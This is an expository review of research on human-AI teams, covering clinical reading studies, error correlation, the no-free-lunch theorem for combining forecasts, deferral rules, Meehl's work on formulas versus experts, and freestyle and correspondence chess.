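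A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is right in more of the disagreements, so the person has to be more selective to add anything. On the bleeding videos, the AI was right in 1,025 of 1,510 disagreements, and the clinicians would have needed a selectivity of 2.11 but reached only 1.34. The colitis clinicians were no better at judging when to hold out, with a selectivity of 1.17, but they needed just 0.82 because they were right in most of their disagreements with the AI.

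The colitis clinicians were more accurate than the AI, so the team had to beat the clinicians' own unaided score. With the AI, they got 70 more readings right, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. But a net 37 of those 70 came from cases where the clinicians had already agreed with the AI. In those cases, they corrected 52 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. An AI that agrees with you gives you little reason to change your mind, so some of the gain may have come from simply looking again, as it apparently did in the German and Norwegian rheumatology trial.

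The two studies with a real AI look different. The one on growths in the large bowel uses data from Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. The 21 endoscopists kept 64% of their answers when they were right and the AI was wrong, but only 23% when they were wrong and the AI was right. This ability to tell good advice from bad raised their score more than three points above their unaided score. The orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures were even better at this, but the study had only seven of them and twelve X-rays, so their nine-point gain could be due in large part to which X-rays the researchers picked.

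Real systems may tend to fail in ways that clinicians can recognise, whereas researchers who simulate an AI choose which cases it gets wrong and may leave no such clues. But both real systems were also weaker than the clinicians, so these data can't separate the two explanations. The evidence is also thinner than seven studies would suggest, because three of them drew on the same pool of 274 clinicians. How the clinician and the AI interact may also matter. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, compared several arrangements and found that none was best for every kind of image.

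### When both are wrong about the same cases

A person can correct the AI only where she is right and it is wrong, and the number of such cases depends on how far their errors overlap. Error correlation measures this. It is zero if knowing that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the other, positive if they tend to be wrong on the same cases, and negative if they tend to be wrong on different ones. If $e_H$ and $e_{AI}$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the error correlation, then

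$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_{AI} + \rho \sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\, e_{AI}(1-e_{AI})}$$

The invented doctor from earlier is right on 74% of cases and the AI on 90%, so in 1,000 cases she makes 260 errors and it makes 100. With those totals, the number of cases they both get wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the doctor wrong | Best possible score | Selectivity needed |
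|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | 100 | 260 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 0 | 26 | 74 | 234 | 97.4% | 3.2 |
| 0.26 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 94% | 5 |
| 0.56 | 100 | 0 | 160 | 90% | Impossible |

At a correlation of 0.56, the doctor is wrong on every case that the AI gets wrong, so she cannot correct any of its errors, although she is right three times out of four and the correlation is well short of 1. At 0.26, she could correct 40 of the AI's errors, but she would have to find them among 240 disagreements. More overlap between their errors therefore lowers the highest accuracy the team can reach and makes the doctor less likely to be right when she disagrees with the AI.

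Low error correlation is not enough for a team to beat its better member, though. In the knee study, the correlation works out at about 0.04, so the errors were nearly independent, but the team still did worse than the AI alone. In the study of growths in the large bowel, the correlation was about 0.36, and the team beat both partners. The knee radiologists had more room to improve on the AI than their counterparts in the bowel study, but they made poor use of that room.

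People and language models can make very similar errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On a benchmark of questions about future events, their errors, measured by size and direction, had a correlation of 0.96. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. On predictions of how 43 social-science experiments would turn out, the correlation was 0.22.

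Byun and Wilder consider a forecaster who doesn't know how accurate the AI is, as is usual with a new model. She assumes only that its forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship to the truth. They prove that if her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can give the AI a small weight and be sure of doing better than she would alone. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of this only when the AI's guaranteed signal is strong enough, or her own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. In either case, the proof guarantees that the team beats the human alone (augmentation), but not that it also beats the AI alone (synergy).

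They also tried to reduce the overlap with prompts, for example by asking the model to predict and correct people's mistakes. Only one prompt, which told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social-science experiments, made the correlation negative. It also made the model's own forecasts worse, raising their average squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining these forecasts with the human ones cut the human error by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary forecasts. The gain is small, but it shows that the AI that scores highest alone is not necessarily the best one to work with.

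### Different information and different ability

Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences in error to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, or they may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it. The researchers ran an experiment on each source.

In the experiment on information, the AI was a simple statistical model trained to predict house prices from the address, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw the AI's estimates, and then gave their final estimates. Half of the participants had the same facts as the AI. The others also had a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

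| Average error | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts as the AI | \$251,282 | \$163,080 | \$160,095 |
| Facts and a photograph | \$200,510 | \$163,080 | \$148,009 |

When participants and the AI had the same facts, the team's lead over the AI could easily have been chance. When participants also had the photograph, the team was clearly better than the AI, although participants alone were still well behind it. People who were worse at the task overall improved on a stronger AI because they had information it lacked, which none of the seven clinical studies showed. Numerical answers also helped. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, a figure in between can beat both, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question.

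The photograph was an advantage only because the researchers withheld it from the AI. Similarly, a radiologist who reads the patient's notes has an advantage only until the AI gets them too.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens as the person's and the AI's information overlaps more. They assume that people count shared evidence twice, as the chest X-ray radiologists seemed to. In their model, even a weak AI helps when there is little overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. With heavy overlap, the best decision-maker is always the person alone or the AI alone, rather than the person with AI help.

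In the experiment on ability, Hemmer and colleagues asked 144 people to identify distorted images of things like dogs and aeroplanes. Each person worked with one of two AIs. One had ordinary training. The researchers trained the other with examples of people's answers so that it would do well on the images people found hard. On the 15 images in the experiment, each AI alone was wrong 26.7% of the time, and people alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Teams with the ordinary AI were wrong 24.7% of the time, and teams with the specially trained AI 14.6%.

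The special training gave people more errors to correct, and the errors were also easier to spot. When their own answers could improve on the AI's, participants with the ordinary AI achieved 58% of the possible gain, and those with the specially trained one achieved 89%. People can easily overrule an AI that mistakes an obvious dog for a car, but an error on an image that baffles everyone is harder to correct.

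But on the full set of test images, the specially trained AI was wrong 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary one. The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two would score the same. A hospital that bought an AI like this would give up some accuracy in the hope that its staff would more than make up the difference, and would be worse off whenever they were too busy to check.

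Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022, as Ferrario summarises, that a team can't beat its better member if that member does at least as well as the other on every type of case and the team's error rate on each type lies between theirs. The person doesn't have to be better than the AI on average, but she has to be better on some types of case, and somebody has to know which ones.

### Why confidence can't settle it

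Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team can't reliably find out where each partner is better by asking both how sure they are, even if both are honest and accurate about their own uncertainty. They assume that each forecaster, human or AI, is calibrated, which means, for example, that exactly 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be positive. A rule then turns the forecasters' probabilities into a yes or a no.

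A rule is reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy. The theorem shows that every reliable rule follows the same forecaster every time, except possibly when another forecaster gives 0% or 100%. (If the chosen forecaster gives exactly 50%, the rule must still give the same answer each time.) Any rule that goes further in combining the forecasts will be less accurate than every forecaster in some setting.

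To prove this, Peng and colleagues take any rule that sometimes contradicts each forecaster and build a set of cases in which those contradictions are mistakes. Here is an invented example. A doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient is ill, and the rule is to diagnose illness when the average is above 50%.

| Patients | Doctor | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
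| 3 healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 12 ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. Working alone, each gets 5 of the 34 patients wrong. Averaging their probabilities gets 6 wrong, because every healthy patient is then classified as ill. Following whichever of the two is more confident produces the same 6 errors.

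The doctor's 80% is correct across all 15 patients but badly wrong for the three to whom the AI gives 40%, none of whom is ill. Her confidence is calibrated on its own, but not once we also consider the AI's. Only certainty avoids this problem, because if everyone she rates at 100% is ill, they are ill whatever rating the AI gives them. So one safe arrangement is to let one partner decide and have the other step in only when completely sure, to catch obvious mistakes.

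Campagner and colleagues overstate the theorem when they cite it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for simple rules. It rules out only a guarantee that holds in every conceivable setting. A rule that fails on the 34 patients above may work well on the patients a hospital actually sees, and the theorem does not establish how often that happens.

Combining forecasts can still be safe if the forecasters' errors are independent, but nobody can simply assume that about a person and an AI. Another option is to collect records of both forecasts and the actual outcomes. In the invented example, the records would show that a patient with one rating of 80% and one of 40% is always healthy, and a rule based on those records would make no errors. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, with restrictions on the kinds of cases that can arise, and with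 other measures of error. For example, if a forecast is scored by its squared distance from the truth, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse forecaster.

Stronger assumptions allow a more specific answer. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a signal-detection model, in which each partner's evidence is a noisy, bell-curved signal and confidence reflects its strength. In this model, if the correlation between the partners' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can achieve synergy. For two equally accurate partners, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, though this becomes exact only when both are barely better than chance. So if two experts are each right 80% of the time, an error correlation of 0.7 isn't enough to conclude that they can help each other, even though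 it is below 0.8.

Neither result covers a conversation that produces an answer neither partner started with. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. After seeing which regions of the scan the AI relied on and comparing them with the patient's history, she may conclude that the growth is benign. Their experiments did not allow this kind of discussion. People sometimes gave better final answers than either partner had alone. But across all the houses and images, those gains were smaller than the losses from final answers that were worse than both partners' or that made a correct AI answer worse.

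## Does a fixed rule combine the two better than a person does?

In nearly every case in the knee-scan study, at least one of the radiologist and the AI was initially right, but the radiologists often chose the wrong answer when the two disagreed. A fixed formula could make the choice instead. On Agarwal's chest X-rays, a formula that merged the radiologists' estimates with the AI's did better than the AI alone.

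This approach is statistical combination. The person and the AI answer separately, and a formula merges their answers without any discussion between them.

### How the formula works

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use a simple version for questions with two possible answers. The person and the AI each give an answer and a level of confidence. The formula turns each answer into a number, whose size is the confidence and whose sign is the answer: plus for yes, minus for no. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds them up:

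$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M \qquad P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_M$ are the signed confidences of the person and the machine, $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ are their weights, and $\beta_0$ allows for one answer being more common than the other. A computer finds the weights that would have best predicted the answers in past cases where the answers are known. A partner gets a large weight if it is accurate and is more confident when right than when wrong.

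The invented AI is right on 90% of cases and the doctor on 74%. Suppose past cases give the AI a weight of 4 and the doctor a weight of 3, with $\beta_0$ at zero. For one patient, the doctor says "ill" with a confidence of 0.9 and the AI says "healthy" with a confidence of 0.2. The score is 3 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.9, which makes the probability of illness about 87%. The formula therefore gives the doctor's answer, although she is less accurate overall. This is the right choice if the weights fit the past cases well, because about 87 in every 100 patients with this score were then ill. If the AI's confidence had been 0.8, the score would have been −0.5 and the probability 38%, and the formula would have given the AI's answer.

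The no-free-lunch theorem shows that confidence alone can't guarantee a good choice, which is why the record of past cases matters.

### Blurred pictures

Yáñez's formula simplifies one from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted photographs with four levels of visual noise and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same 4,800 photographs. The researchers then combined the answers of two people, two programs, or one of each.

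They set a harder test than synergy. A mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, so it couldn't pass just because two judges tend to do better than one. Mixed pairs had an advantage, because a person and a program leaned towards the same labels less often than two people or two programs did. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 for mixed pairs and roughly 0.7 for the others. (This correlation measures how strongly each partner favours each label, so it isn't the same as error correlation.)

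Even so, mixed pairs passed the test only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that a lower correlation would let mixed pairs pass with a larger gap in accuracy, but that they would fail if the gap were large enough, even at a correlation of zero.

They also measured how much confidence ratings help. On the noisiest pictures, a basic version of the formula was right 63.6% of the time without any ratings, 68.6% with the person's ratings, 70.7% with the program's and 72.2% with both. The person's ratings improved accuracy even though they were only low, medium or high.

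### Neuroscientists and language models

Yáñez and colleagues tested their formula on a task where language models do better than experts. Their study was behind the 2025 announcement that human-AI teams beat "superhuman machines". Participants saw two versions of the summary of a published neuroscience study, one with the real results and one that GPT-4 had altered, and had to pick the real one. The researchers used 100 such pairs and had 503 answers from 171 neuroscience experts, plus answers from three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. A model's answer was the version whose text it predicted better, and its confidence was the difference in how well it predicted the two.

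The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's answer still improved every model and every combination of models. The researchers tested the formula on each pair of summaries using weights learned from the other 99, so the weights weren't fitted to the answers used to test them.

When the researchers combined the answers without considering each partner's confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. But on Steyvers's noisy pictures, Yáñez's formula made mixed teams equally accurate whether or not it included confidence, probably because the image programs were highly confident about nearly everything.

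The result shows that a weaker partner can improve a stronger one, but the researchers chose conditions that favoured this outcome. They excluded the summaries that human experts had altered, because the models' lead was larger on those, and they also excluded the best-performing models. They acknowledge that a team might bring no gain when one partner is vastly superior, and that it would not help a partner who is never wrong.

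### Doctors and five language models

Combining answers is harder when the question is open-ended. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the study behind the Max Planck Society's announcement about mixed groups. The researchers took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors on the platform had supplied. They gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

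Software first matched every answer to a standard medical dictionary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then got points equal to the full weight of a doctor or model that ranked it first, half the weight of one that ranked it second, one-third of the weight of one that ranked it third, and so on. Adding up the points gave the group's list.

The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest. Every weight started at 1. After each case, the weights of those who had been right went up, and they went up more if the others had been wrong. In a group of six, a lone correct member's weight rose by five sixths of a point, while no weights changed if all six were right. Many doctors had diagnosed only a few cases, so the researchers gave all the doctors a single shared weight.

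Adding a single doctor improved each of the five models, and the group of all five, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, usually first.

Open-ended questions also make pooling easier in one respect. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but with thousands of possible diseases, their wrong answers can differ. The correct diagnosis then gets points from several lists, while the points for wrong diagnoses are spread across many diseases. Zöller and colleagues found that when a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same disease first.

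The size of the benefit in a real clinic is uncertain. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded routine cases and very hard ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore think the gains are probably an upper limit.

### A person or a second AI?

Two opinions are usually better than one, so adding a second AI might have produced any of these gains as easily as adding a person. All three studies examined this possibility.

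Steyvers and colleagues found cases in which pairing a program with a person worked better than pairing it with a second program, even though both programs were more accurate than the person. Yáñez and colleagues found the same with language models, where a neuroscientist and a Llama model outperformed two Llama models. But the Llama models were three sizes of one family, and the same questions tended to be hard for all three. A second Llama model could therefore add little, so it was easy for a neuroscientist to add more.

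Zöller's comparison is fairer because its models came from five companies. Pooling all five made the correct diagnosis more likely to appear somewhere on the list than with any single model, but it ranked that diagnosis first only about as often as the best model did. Adding a doctor improved the results further, so the doctor contributed something that the extra models had not. The models' answers overlapped more with one another than with doctors' answers, and the difference was greatest when the models were wrong.

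The doctor contributed least when the model was best. A group of doctors also gained more from adding either of the two best models than from adding another doctor. If a hospital already has several doctors' opinions on a case, the next should probably come from an AI.

### Letting one of them decide

Deferral is a rule that sends each case to either the person or the AI for the decision. The simplest version hands over a case whenever the AI's confidence is low, but this ignores how good the person is. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred scan and doctors have a 50% chance, the AI should keep the case. If the AI has a 90% chance on another scan and doctors have a 97% chance, it should hand that one over. To get the most right answers, the rule should defer when

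$$P(\text{person right} \mid \text{case}) > P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{case})$$

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018 that an AI should learn to defer in this way, taking into account the strengths and biases of the person who would receive the case. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train one system both to answer cases and to decide which ones to defer. The system treats "defer" as one more possible answer, and its training data include which cases the human expert got right. It can then be poor at cases the expert handles well, because it can pass them to the expert.

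CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, lets an existing medical AI defer to clinicians without being retrained. It learns from past cases the range of AI scores in which clinicians were more reliable, and sends new cases in that range to them. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These results were calculated from old records, so they don't show how clinicians would behave in such a system. Clinicians might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

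Deferral also produced the 0.4-point gain in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The researchers put each question to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times and took its most common answer. They also recruited more than 420 people online and had at least three answer each question. A rule then chose between the AI's answer and the people's majority answer, using confidence thresholds learned from part of the data.

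The full set had 1,886 questions, but the researchers dropped 300 that were too easy for the AI and used 40% of the rest to set the thresholds. On the remaining 952, the people scored 49.9%, the AI 68.9% and the rule 69.3%. The rule therefore got about four more questions right than the AI did, and the study was far too small to show whether a gain of this size was real.

People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule would have scored about 78%. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that potential gain, because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right. The best rules therefore kept the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions.

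This result is consistent with the more encouraging ones. The AI led by 19 points, and Steyvers had found that mixed pairs win only when the gap is small. The participants were members of the public, some of whom faced graduate-level science questions, whereas Yáñez and Zöller used answers from trained experts. Still, the result suggests that the benefits of statistical combination in those studies may not carry over to tasks where the AI performs much better than people but detects its own mistakes poorly.

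### Giving them separate jobs

The person and the AI can do different parts of the work instead of sharing a decision. In *Radiology* in 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed separating the roles of AI and radiologist, because radiologists have often failed to benefit from AI advice. They describe three arrangements. The AI can go first, for instance by gathering the relevant history before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can interpret the scan first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the hospital can divide the cases and let the AI handle some alone, much as screening programmes already use AI to sort mammograms.

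Their article proposes these arrangements but does not test them. Agarwal's calculations support the third, since the best plan for those radiologists mostly kept the AI's output separate from the human reading. There is much less evidence on dividing the work within a case.

*Toward Human AI Complementarity* reports a small test in which GPT-5-mini split each difficult question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and then assembled a final answer. This helped with some long texts and factual searches, but the gains came from no more than about 30 questions per source. The method failed when the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. GPT-5-mini split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance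 to judge that.

### The formula against the person

The most direct way to compare a formula with a person is to give both the same two opinions to combine. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Eleven experienced radiologists in London each read 100 brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether a tumour would show up brightly with the dye. An AI trained on brain scans did the same task.

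In one arrangement, the radiologist saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. In the other, a formula adjusted the AI's prediction using the radiologist's answer and confidence. The researchers tuned the formula on some cases and tested it on others. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bright tumours correctly predicted and the share of other scans correctly cleared.

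| Source of the final answer | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% | 65.8% to 73.9% |
| Radiologist who saw the AI's prediction | 74.3% | 71.1% to 77.5% |
| AI alone | 82.4% | 77.4% to 87.4% |
| Formula combining the AI and the radiologist | 84.1% | 79.1% to 89.1% |

The formula did almost ten points better than the radiologists who made the final decision themselves. It beat the AI alone by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. It correctly cleared more scans than the AI (77.9% against 72.7%) but caught slightly fewer bright tumours (91.0% against 92.0%), so whether it was an improvement depends on whether false alarms or missed tumours matter more.

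Ruffle and colleagues describe the formula as an AI agent supported by a radiologist. That overstates their contact, because the AI produced its output without input from the radiologist, and the formula changed that output afterwards.

A simpler rule, tested in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), needs no weights or past cases. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this rule with recorded answers from ten datasets, covering tasks from detecting skin cancer to detecting fake videos. It did better than people who had received AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

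The comparison isn't quite even, because the rule calls on a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. The second person also had the advantage of having no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person agreed with it only 47% of the time. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

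A fixed rule can outperform a person with AI advice more easily than it can outperform the AI alone. This rule overrides the AI only when two people both disagree with it. If the doctors are right 74% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, two doctors would outvote the AI in about 116 of 1,000 cases. They would be right in 55 of those cases and wrong in 61. The rule would therefore be right 89.4% of the time, well above the invented doctor's 82% with AI advice but just below the AI's 90%.

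Berger's averages point to a similar result. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. By a rough calculation, the tiebreakers corrected the AI in about 6% of cases and overruled its correct answers in another 6%, so the rule would be about as accurate as the AI alone across the ten datasets. It could do better or worse in individual datasets. The rule was poorly suited to the hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's answer was little better than a coin toss.

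### Pooling without discussion

The "team" in these studies is a calculation that combines people's answers with an AI's. The people did not work with the AI in the ordinary sense, and they need not know that their answers were used this way. Yáñez's neuroscientists, for example, had given theirs for an earlier study.

A calculation can still produce a top diagnosis that no member put first. Under Zöller's scoring, if three equally weighted members put different diseases first but all put the same disease second, that disease gets 1.5 points and each first choice gets 1. But the formula uses only the members' answers, not their reasons, so it can't add a disease that nobody listed, get more information from the patient, or detect that one member misread a blood test.

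Pooling also works partly because the person and the AI answer separately. When GPT-4 saw doctors' diagnoses before giving a second opinion, its list tended to repeat theirs, and a formula would have counted that repetition as extra support. Discussion might still improve reasoning enough to make up for the lost independence, but studies that merge separate answers can't test that.

Zöller and colleagues suggest showing the pooled list to the physician who makes the final diagnosis, but leave open whether this would make her more accurate. As with AI advice, she would still have to decide when to trust an answer that is usually better than her own.

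## Does the human contribution survive as the machine improves?

A person improves on a machine only in cases where she is right and it is wrong, and a better machine leaves fewer such cases. Psychologists were already debating whether any would remain in the 1950s, when the machine was a short formula. Chess players have since faced the same question as computers went from weak opponents to unbeatable ones.

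### Overruling a formula

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. An expert can study the whole case and form a judgment, or a clerk can put a few facts into a formula based on past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

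Later research mostly agreed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Meehl wrote in a later preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of these studies favoured the experts, but Grove's paper found experts substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47%, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest.

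A common objection was that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, for reasons in his own life, whatever the reoffending rate among delinquents like him. Meehl agreed that cases are unique, and gave an example in which an expert should overrule the formula. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs.

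A broken leg is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that the professor will stay in, but most of what experts notice is weaker evidence. Suppose he goes out on 900 of 1,000 evenings and the formula always predicts that he will. On 5 evenings he has a broken leg and stays in, so overruling the formula gains 5 correct predictions. On another 100 evenings he looks tired, and he goes out on 85 of them. His tiredness is real evidence, because it makes him less likely to go out. But someone who overrules the formula whenever he looks tired will be right 15 times and wrong 85 times, which is 70 fewer correct predictions than the formula would make.

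Experts seem to make this mistake often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. In one study it describes, a formula for detecting progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and 75% with the formula's results, while inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% on their own and 68% with the results. The formula helped both groups, but both would have done better to copy it, as would the doctors who used GPT-4 in 2023. Dawes and colleagues thought that experts might gain an advantage by overruling the formula less often, though nobody had tested this properly.

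Evidence from business gives the idea some support. Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied demand forecasts at four companies whose planners could adjust a formula's output. As Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. One plausible reason is that planners make large changes when they know something definite, such as a big customer's cancellation, and small ones on a hunch.

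The formulas also depended on people. In one early comparison, even the "facts" that went into the formula were partly the impressions of psychiatric raters. People still made the observations there, and the formula replaced them only in combining those observations.

### Teams at the chessboard

Chess offers a longer record, because people have kept playing alongside computers as the computers improved. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes playing Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in 1998, with each of them using a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov's advantage had been in calculating tactics, and now both players had a machine to do that.

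In 2005, a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, because the player planned for the long term while the laptop prevented tactical blunders. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters who had better equipment. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions, and concludes that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

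Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in how people use software, says in *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025) that the winning team instead played whatever move the computer recommended. If so, the machines alone won the most famous victory credited to human-machine teams. Kasparov's version seems more likely, since three computers will sometimes recommend different moves, and someone then has to choose one or tell the computers to look further. Neither account measures how much the amateurs' choices contributed.

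*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* offers better evidence than the anecdote. It used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants between 2005 and 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their mistakes. Some of the computers had more time to calculate, which may have helped them. Because the lists rank only the best performances, they show that many teams played extremely well but not how much a typical person added.

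Even so, in chess during those years, a weaker partner does seem to have improved a stronger one, which was rare in the pooled experiments. It helped that the person could direct the computer's search instead of just accepting or rejecting its answer. She could have it examine a quiet move more deeply, or try a plan whose benefits lay further ahead than it normally searched.

This advantage lasted for some time. A team led by Anson Williams of England won a 30-player freestyle event in 2014, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the field included specialists in pure computer chess, but entrants chose their own hardware and programs, so Williams may have won partly because of better machines. There is little evidence after that. In a post on a forum for this kind of chess, Ozymandias (2019)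 could list only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade, the last in 2017.

### What is left for a correspondence player

Chess programs are now far stronger than any person. They play at about 3600 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, according to Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Nielsen puts the best humans at around 2850. For a gap of 750 points, the scale predicts that the weaker player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, will be

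$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{750/400}} \approx 0.013$$

That is a little over one point in a hundred games. The figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other. It also measures how a person would score against the program, and someone who would lose every game to it might still occasionally improve its play.

The best place to look for such improvements is correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and use any program. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who had the same software. In one game, a published guide, following the programs of the time, recommended a line that won a pawn. The extra pawn was worthless because the opponent could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards chose a different move, which led to a winning endgame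 too far ahead for the programs to calculate, and his opponent resigned more than fifty moves later.

Edwards says this changed within about two years, when programs began using neural networks to evaluate positions. He checked his old games with the new programs and found serious errors in almost every game. He thinks a person's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre for a very long time in positions with locked pawns. He tried this in the world final and needed 37 moves to induce one small weakness. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn.

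That final lasted more than two years. Edwards won it with two wins and 14 draws, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) points out that one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Leaving those games aside, the other 120 produced one ordinary win. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) reports that by late 2025 about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws, and organisers were testing a scoring system to separate better draws from worse ones.

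The 98% draw rate can't prove that people now add nothing, because these tournaments have no computer-only entrants to compare with. If both sides play almost perfectly and perfect play leads to a draw, a person who improved the computer's moves would still draw. The draws do show that any improvement a person makes now has very little effect on results. Differences in hardware may matter more. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards blames the poor showing of Russian players in a team championship mainly on sanctions, which had cut them off from powerful computers.

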